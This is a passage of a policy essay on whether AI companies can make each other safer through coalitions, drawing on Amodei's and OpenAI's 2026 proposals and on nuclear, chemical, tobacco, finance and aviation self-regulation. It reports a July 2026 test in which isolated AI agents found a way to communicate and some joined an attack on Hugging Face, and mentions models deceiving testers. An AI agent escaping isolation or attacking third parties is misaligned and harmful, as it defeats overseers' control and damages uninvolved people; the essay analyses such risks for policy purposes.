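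Suppose ten companies share a reputation, and an accident at any one of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost sales, spread evenly. One company could prevent an accident by spending $3 billion, but it would save only $1 billion of its own sales, so it doesn't. The other nine would save $9 billion between them, which gives them good reason to pressure the first company or even pay for its precautions. According to King, Lenox and Barnett, companies in this position can either try to distinguish themselves from the rest of the industry or raise its standards together. American nuclear operators chose to raise standards together after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

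AI companies had an accident of this kind in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure. He said similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

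The attack harmed a company that had no part in the tests, but it is less clear that it damaged the reputation of OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic listed its shares in November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors evidently did not hold the July attack against Anthropic much, though they may have been rewarding it for seeming more careful than OpenAI.

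A shared reputation doesn't always make companies safer. If companies lose sales whenever the public hears of an accident, they have a reason to prevent accidents, but they also have a reason to hide them, which is often cheaper. A coalition that relies on this motive needs outsiders to report accidents.

### What each tool changes

Coalitions can influence companies' decisions in several ways, including by sharing warnings. If one developer discovers that its model can deceive the people testing it and tells the others, they learn that rushing is more dangerous than they had assumed. Some may then slow down out of self-interest.

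Common tests give companies an agreed meaning of "careful". Without one, each company can describe whatever it already does as careful, and no one can say it broke its promise. However, a test doesn't force a company to act on the result. Mowshowitz pointed out that the major developers already test their models before release, and he doubted that tests or audits would have "teeth". He also thought a company could easily game a requirement to write risk reports if it wanted to.

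Pooled research makes it easier for companies to be careful. If it saves a careful company 2.5 units, the company gets 8.5 instead of 6 when its competitor is careful, and 4.5 instead of 2 when its competitor rushes. Care is then the better choice in both cases, as it was with the penalty, but nobody has to catch or punish companies that rush. Pooled research can't always save that much, though. Several companies can share the work of inventing a safety test, but each still has to delay its own model while it runs the test and fixes any problems it finds.

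Outside verification changes the payoffs indirectly, by making others more likely to notice when a company rushes, so smaller penalties are enough to deter it. It also lets companies make conditional promises, such as "we will wait if you do", which neither side has much reason to trust if it can't see what the other is doing.

A coalition can impose penalties of its own by expelling a member, publicly criticising it or cutting it off from shared warnings. These penalties hurt a member only as much as it values what it would lose. If membership is worth 1 unit to a company, the threat of expulsion won't stop it from rushing to gain 2 units.

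*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) combines most of these tools into one scheme. In this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers, once informed, pause work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger and look for a remedy during the pause, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

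The scheme removes one reason to hide a bad result, because a developer that reports a failure doesn't fall behind while it fixes the problem. But the scheme also stops competitors that may have done nothing wrong, and they have an obvious reason to deny that their own models are similar. Alaga and Schuett described four versions. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. In the other three, developers agree in advance when they will pause, share a single auditor, or have a legal duty to test and pause. The game suggests that the voluntary version would work only if developers cared a good deal about public pressure.

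### Slowing down alone

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Defenders of coalitions can cite this as an example of a company refusing to accept the payoff of 2. It is willing to be careful on its own when it is far enough ahead, but otherwise wants its competitors to be careful too. A sceptic would add that Anthropic presumably knew about its competitors when it made the promise. Both could be right, but neither view gives much reason to rely on a promise that one company makes alone.

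In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he feared competitors would not want to coordinate, according to Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models anyway. It said afterwards the pause had come at a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

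Anthropic also slowed down without an agreement. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its behaviour, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. He called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had meanwhile released four new frontier models since mid-October.

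If the table's payoffs were accurate, neither company would have paused. Perhaps the companies feared an accident more than the table assumes, or lost less by being careful alone. The pauses are some evidence against the claim that being careful alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage. But they were fairly short, and Anthropic continued smaller research projects that will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News.

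### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

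Amodei thought the pause that people were calling for as early as 2023 would have achieved little then. Models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone in a sustained way, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If his argument is right, slowing down would do more than delay the same danger, provided companies spent the extra time on safety.

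In the first of his plan's three steps, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Its evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report but not delete a finding for being unfavourable.

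In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for this agreement. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, perhaps including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Infobae observed that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it but had not promised to slow down on its own. That was a fair description in September, but it makes sense to start with the evaluators because, in the game, companies that cannot check on each other have little reason to slow down together.

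The other leading companies welcomed the essay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Altman wrote he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto).

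Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. In the game, each company does better when the other is careful, whether or not it is careful itself, so even a company that intends to rush would praise a plan for everyone to slow down. Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence than Musk's three words, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

### From promises to law

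Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was mainly about legislation. He set out five principles for laws on companies that develop AI at or near the frontier, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
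- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safeguards to match.

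The waiting period would give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is roughly what we would expect from the game, since a company can wait longer without falling behind if its competitors have to wait too. Anthropic may instead want to test the idea before trying a longer wait.

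In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes a way for companies to become more careful without a coalition or a law, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few recruits have told them, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this would reward careful companies with talented staff. This approach probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and understand, and less well for routine security or a decision not to train a model.

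He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this makes it a bad trade-off. In his view, Anthropic draws competitors into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to be safe, and even the best safety practices are still badly inadequate.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo called *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they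 would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that they asked other developers to make the same commitment.

The memo makes the defenders' argument from the point of view of a company competing to develop AI. OpenAI says it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards. Common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does.

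OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the prediction is as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

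Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed shared measures on 22 November, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer's models could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

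### The missing penalty

The main objection to all these voluntary schemes is that they lack the penalty the game requires, so a company that promises to be careful if others are has the same temptation to be careless as before. As Diario TI notes, the OpenAI memo does not specify who would check that developers respected the limits or what would happen to one that didn't. It also gives governments no particular role.

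Some supporters of cooperation trust the companies more. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that developers can avoid a race to the bottom by working together. It cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If companies believed each other's promises of this kind, they would have much less reason to race. But a company could avoid keeping such a promise by deciding that its competitor was not safety-conscious enough.

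A penalty would not make every company want an agreement, because the leader and its pursuers would gain different amounts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Suppose an agreement to be careful preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader gets 9 and its competitor 3. The competitor already gets 3 when both rush, so it gains nothing by agreeing. An agreement that is good for safety may therefore need to offer the trailing companies something, such as access to the leader's safety research.

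Amodei accepts that voluntary promises are not enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed joint pledges such as the White House Accord but argued that a single company breaking its commitments could endanger the public. He thinks only law can ensure that every company complies. This concedes the objection to voluntary bodies, and Anthropic's own change of policy in February supports his view.

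Amodei still wants companies to cooperate until laws are in place because, as he wrote in September, "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. This is a reasonable defence of coalitions as a stopgap, as long as they don't make the law less likely to pass.

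A law can also set its penalty too low. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a company with annual revenue of $65 billion brings in that much about every eight minutes. Letting authorities block a model, as Amodei proposes, would be a much stronger deterrent, since a company gains very little by rushing to build a model it can't use or sell.

Some politicians want to go further. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded to the second essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

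American law could do little to penalise a developer in China, so Amodei wants to block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country. He argues that this would preserve the American lead and give companies room to develop their models more carefully. In the game, it would raise the payoff for being careful while a competitor rushes. But Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The export controls may therefore make it harder to reach the international agreement that Amodei also wants.

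## The conditional view and the record of other industries

Amodei admits that voluntary promises are not enough, which brings him close to a third position in this dispute. People who hold it think self-interest can make companies careful, but only if somebody inspects them, careless companies face consequences, and a public regulator will act when the private body fails. They argue mostly from the history of other dangerous industries.

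In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, argues for combining industry and state oversight of AI. He wants developers to evaluate each other's models and independent auditors to check that they respect agreed limits, with the state as a "background enforcer." Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, similarly concluded that most chemical companies may comply with a voluntary code only if someone forces it on the minority that free rides. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that oil companies would not reduce risk enough without effective oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce it as far as possible.

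The game in the previous section helps to explain why the conditions go together. In that game, only an expected penalty above 2 stops a company from rushing. Suppose a private body has good inspectors who catch half of all careless members, but its board of members never fines anyone more than 1. The expected penalty is then at most 0.5. Suppose also that a regulator can impose a penalty of 8, but has few experts and catches only one careless company in ten. Its expected penalty is 0.8. If the private inspectors tell the regulator what they find, the expected penalty rises to 4.

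### How nuclear operators inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American public support for nuclear power fell to 46%, from a record 69% two years earlier, according to Live Science. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a private safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

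INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, and it watches operators at work and examines the plant's equipment, training and management. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades confidential, but it presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The industry's chief executives also learn at an annual meeting how each other's plants have done. An executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face people who know that another accident anywhere could close their own reactors.

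A bad grade also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance, so the owner of a badly run plant can't avoid the higher premium by going uninsured. Finally, a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has its own inspectors and can shut a reactor down.

In the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and judged the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. But the system failed seriously at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the owner's board. The owner's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

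In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that performance at Peach Bottom was declining, and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low," sent another team in April 1986 and met him privately that month. The NRC also criticised the managers in a report in June, and its chairman met the chief executive in November. By then INPO had inspected the plant again and raised its grade to 4.

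On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors shut down. It had learned that month that control-room operators were sometimes asleep or absent (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The company's own investigators heard allegations that essentially all the operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. Some had played video games, and licensed operators had fought with rubber bands in the control room.

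Even then the company blamed the operators and not its management. INPO gave the plant another 5 that September. When its inspectors presented their findings the next month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when he had just reorganised. He and Austin both left the company in 1988. The NRC fined the owners $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. It also fined individual operators for the first time.

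INPO had noticed the trouble 27 months before the shutdown, so its inspections worked better than its penalties. Bad grades, private meetings and pressure from other executives did not change how the company ran the plant, and neither did the NRC's private warnings. This suggests that the regulator's power to stop the plant from earning money was the deciding factor, and that the NRC should have used it sooner. People living near Peach Bottom could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their lowest grade. INPO keeps grades confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but this also protects a bad operator from scrutiny by its neighbours and customers.

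A private inspector and a public regulator can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in the years it took to form.

AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO than its admirers suggest. In the 1980s most American utilities sold power to captive local customers at prices set by state regulators, so a utility lost no sales by spending more on safety or helping another utility. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. A model is also harder to inspect than a reactor. Bhardwaj accepts that algorithms are harder to count than nuclear material, and that a model's parameters are easier to hide than a plant. No general rule requires AI developers to buy insurance,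 so insurers have little power over them.

The oil industry tried to copy INPO after Deepwater Horizon. The spill commission wanted an inspection body separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said this body should supplement strong federal regulation. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the Petroleum Institute.

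### Chemical companies and a code without penalties

American chemical companies adopted their safety code, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required all of its roughly 180 members to accept ten principles and over 100 management practices. The code specified procedures but not the results companies had to achieve. For example, it required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive.

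In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two of the three scholars who described the shared-reputation problem, tested whether the code worked. They used the emissions that federal law requires factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest of the industry served as the comparison group. By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the code, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

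King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Adjusting for size and branch matters because the companies in Responsible Care were larger than the others and worked in dirtier branches of the industry.

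The members were also dirtier than similar companies in the same branch, and their relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison rested on little data. They cautiously concluded that Responsible Care had probably not helped, and were less sure that it had done harm. They suggested it might do harm by acting as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, so the bad ones face less outside pressure.

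Such comparisons are difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that expect trouble cutting pollution are more likely to join, members will do badly even if the code helps them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant in question.

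*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow will find the code cheaper to follow and may be more likely to join the programme. But that pressure shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the likely cause.

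By this method, plants in Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of that decline. The method would make the programme look worse than it was if companies under pressure in one state moved dirty production to another. Still, neither this study nor King and Lenox found any sign that the code reduced pollution.

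It seems to have reduced accidents, though. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also found, in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), that taking part lowered accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that would save $180 million a year.

The conditional view does not easily explain this, because Responsible Care required no outside inspection in those years and rarely threatened anyone with a penalty. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies already had good reason to prevent accidents and may only have needed to learn how. We might therefore expect an AI coalition without penalties to do reasonably well at preventing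 the theft of members' models, but badly at persuading members to delay a profitable model that mainly endangers other people.

A second finding is also awkward for the conditional view, which recommends outside certification. From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have an outside body certify them. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

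Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have an excellent system for recording its emissions and still emit a great deal. Similarly, an AI auditor could confirm that a developer has a risk committee and a testing procedure and still miss a dangerous model.

King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders have less data. AI is one of those industries for now, so an AI industry code could fail as badly as Responsible Care did on pollution without anyone being able to show it.

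### The cigarette makers' research committee

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The following month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers announcing the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into smoking.

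The Tobacco Industry Research Committee had features we would normally welcome. A well-known cancer researcher ran its scientific programme, a board of respected scientists advised on grants, and university researchers used the money for genuine research. But much of that research concerned the general biology of disease, not whether cigarettes caused it, and the companies cited the unfinished research as a reason to withhold judgement. They kept the committee running, later as the Council for Tobacco Research, until they had to close it in the late 1990s under a legal settlement with the states.

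In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and had used the committee to do it. She also found that they had an understanding not to do certain research on smoking and health in their own laboratories. (American car makers settled a comparable accusation, about pollution controls, in 1969.)

A coalition's grants and publications are poor evidence of its purpose, since the tobacco committee had plenty of both. A better test is whether the coalition pays for research that could show its members' products to be dangerous, and whether the members change anything when the research does show danger. The tobacco committee would have failed this test within a few years.

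The comparison with AI is weak in one important respect. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI companies stress that theirs could be, and the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that publicly acknowledge the risks. But a company can admit to one danger and cast doubt on another. A developer might fund a lot of research on the risk of biological weapons and very little on whether its chatbot harms lonely teenagers.

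### Brokers who police brokers

American stockbrokers have the strongest self-regulation of any industry discussed here. Congress authorised it in 1938, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the following year. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which says it oversees more than 3,200 firms. Most brokers can't do business unless they belong to FINRA, so expulsion is a serious threat. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

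According to Cato Institute (2026), the SEC gradually took control of more of the private body's decisions, going "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room." Cato accepts that some of this was justified, because a private body that can put a company out of business needs supervision.

The NASD needed supervision in the 1990s. Share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, and dealers on Nasdaq, which the NASD ran, made their money from the gap between their buying and selling prices. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded shares and reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of them. This kept the gap at 25 cents or more, when it might have been 12.5. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would lose an extra $125.

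The SEC concluded in 1996 that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The NASD had to make its regulatory arm more independent and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement.

The NASD had inspectors, could fine and expel its members, and answered to a public regulator, so on paper it met all three conditions. It failed anyway, and two academics noticed the failure using price data that anyone could obtain. The conditional view should probably also require that outsiders can check results for themselves.

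FINRA now has more public governors than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest. FINRA has also begun to inspect some firms every six years instead of every four and to settle more problems informally, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. FINRA may be inspecting less often because it has a better sense of which firms are risky, but the change would also suit members who dislike inspections.

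Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in September 2026, Graham Steele argued that self-regulation is no substitute for a wider framework. The history of the NASD supports his view, but it doesn't show that private bodies add nothing, because the SEC would need thousands more inspectors to do FINRA's work itself. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, is more hopeful and concludes that the federal government should supervise a similar body for AI, as Google and others have since proposed.

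But a small body would depend much more on each member. FINRA can expel one broker out of 3,200 and hardly notice the lost fees, while an AI body that expelled one of its six members would lose a large part of its income and perhaps the company it most needed to watch. Brokers' trades also leave records, and brokers can often repay the people they cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations paper points out that nobody yet has a settled way of measuring how dangerous a frontier model is, and that a certificate for a system that keeps changing soon goes out of date.

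### Coalitions that share information

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team has no power to fine or expel an airline for flying unsafely, yet it has one of the best records of any safety coalition. American airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies formed it in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% within ten years. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which helps to run it, the risk fell by 83%.

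The team's members study what went wrong in a group of similar crashes, list possible remedies, estimate how many of the crashes each would have prevented, and agree to adopt the best ones. They then check whether the risk falls. They also study data from routine flights, which shows near misses. Airlines and pilots contribute this data partly because the programmes that collect it promise not to use it to punish them. One of the most valuable remedies was equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA made it compulsory for airliners.

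Airlines therefore had a public regulator overseeing them, and a separate government agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Shared data doesn't help if nobody acts on it, though. Before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, the FAA had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between planes and helicopters there over about three years.

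The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism has a narrower job. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, when European governments were threatening them with laws on terrorist material. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's "hash", a kind of digital fingerprint, to a shared database. The other members can then detect copies without exchanging the video, and each decides whether to remove them.

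In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them. The other 300,000 got through, many of them edited so that their fingerprints no longer matched. Facebook shared fingerprints of more than 800 versions with the other companies. This surely spared some people from seeing the video, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much the Forum has reduced terrorist material online. Outside researchers can't freely inspect the database, so they can't easily tell how often it leads companies to remove news reports or evidence of war crimes.

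Both bodies resemble today's AI coalitions, which also rely mainly on exchanging information. AI companies can share warnings about particular attacks much as the platforms share fingerprints, but they will find it harder to copy the aviation team. Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, so a remedy that works for one usually works for all, and they rarely lose customers by sharing it. AI companies build their own models, and explaining why one misbehaved could reveal how the company trained it.

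### What the successful cases have in common

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists three features of effective programmes: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on whether members comply, and forums where members can revise the rules. The cases above suggest a longer list:

- Inspectors who don't depend on the company judge its results as well as its procedures.
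- A bad result costs the company something it can't ignore, such as its licence or its insurance.
- A public regulator has its own sources of information and acts when the private body doesn't.
- Outsiders can obtain enough data to check what the private body claims.
- A company can't escape the rules by leaving.
- Members change the rules as they learn.

| | Who checks members | Strongest private penalty | Public regulator | What happened |
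|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | INPO's teams | Bad grades, higher insurance premiums | NRC, which can close plants | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but a long delay at Peach Bottom |
| Chemicals (Responsible Care, to 2004) | Mostly the members themselves | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Environmental and workplace agencies, which did not enforce the code | More pollution than at comparable plants, fewer accidents |
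| Chemicals (from 2005) | Outside certifiers | Expulsion | The same agencies | No detectable further improvement |
| Tobacco (research committee) | Nobody | None | None for the safety of cigarettes until 2009 | Decades of doubt about the dangers of smoking |
| Finance (NASD, then FINRA) | Its own examiners | Fines and expulsion | SEC | Many offenders punished, but the Nasdaq dealers missed |
| Aviation (Commercial Aviation Safety Team) | The FAA, not the team | None | FAA | Risk of death down 83% in about ten years |
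| Online platforms (Global Internet Forum) | No outside inspectors | Loss of membership and the database | None at first, later some European law | Effect unknown |

The list matters most where companies are tempted to let other people bear the harm. Airlines lose money when their planes crash, and they cooperated well under a regulator without adding penalties of their own. Chemical companies could pollute and leave their neighbours to bear the harm, and an industry code without penalties did not stop them.

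The choice of what to measure can also mislead everyone involved. The oil spill commission noted that BP reported its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75% from 1999. During that period, a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP had concentrated on ordinary workplace injuries, such as falls and sprains, and neglected the maintenance and design problems that cause explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting its chatbot's rude answers, which is easy, and taking a decline as a sign that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

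Several of these industries might have become safer without any coalition. The NRC rewrote its rules after Three Mile Island, while reactor operators gained experience and learned that a reliable plant makes more money. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), toxic emissions from the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half over the years King and Lenox studied, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Aircraft and navigation equipment improved too.

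Timing also makes safety bodies look more effective than they are, because industries tend to form them after an unusually bad year. If an industry averages four serious accidents a year and founds a safety body after a year with nine, we would expect accidents to fall by more than half the next year even if the body did nothing.

A comparison group helps to separate these causes, but only the chemical studies had a good one. The favourable verdicts on INPO and the aviation team rest mostly on before-and-after figures and the judgement of people who know the industries well, so the evidence for either is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that in other concentrated industries almost every company tends to join at once, leaving no comparison group. AI has the same problem because so few companies build frontier models.

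In nuclear power, finance and aviation, the public regulator also came first. The NRC was nearly five years old when INPO began, the SEC was about five when the NASD registered, and the FAA was almost forty when the aviation team formed. The NRC was able to shut down Peach Bottom, but no American federal agency has a general power to stop an AI developer from running a dangerous model.

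## Whether members keep their joint commitments

Because no American federal agency has that power, much depends on whether AI companies keep their joint promises. Several groups have tried to measure this, mostly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

The companies that signed the White House commitments made eight promises, including to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept their promises.

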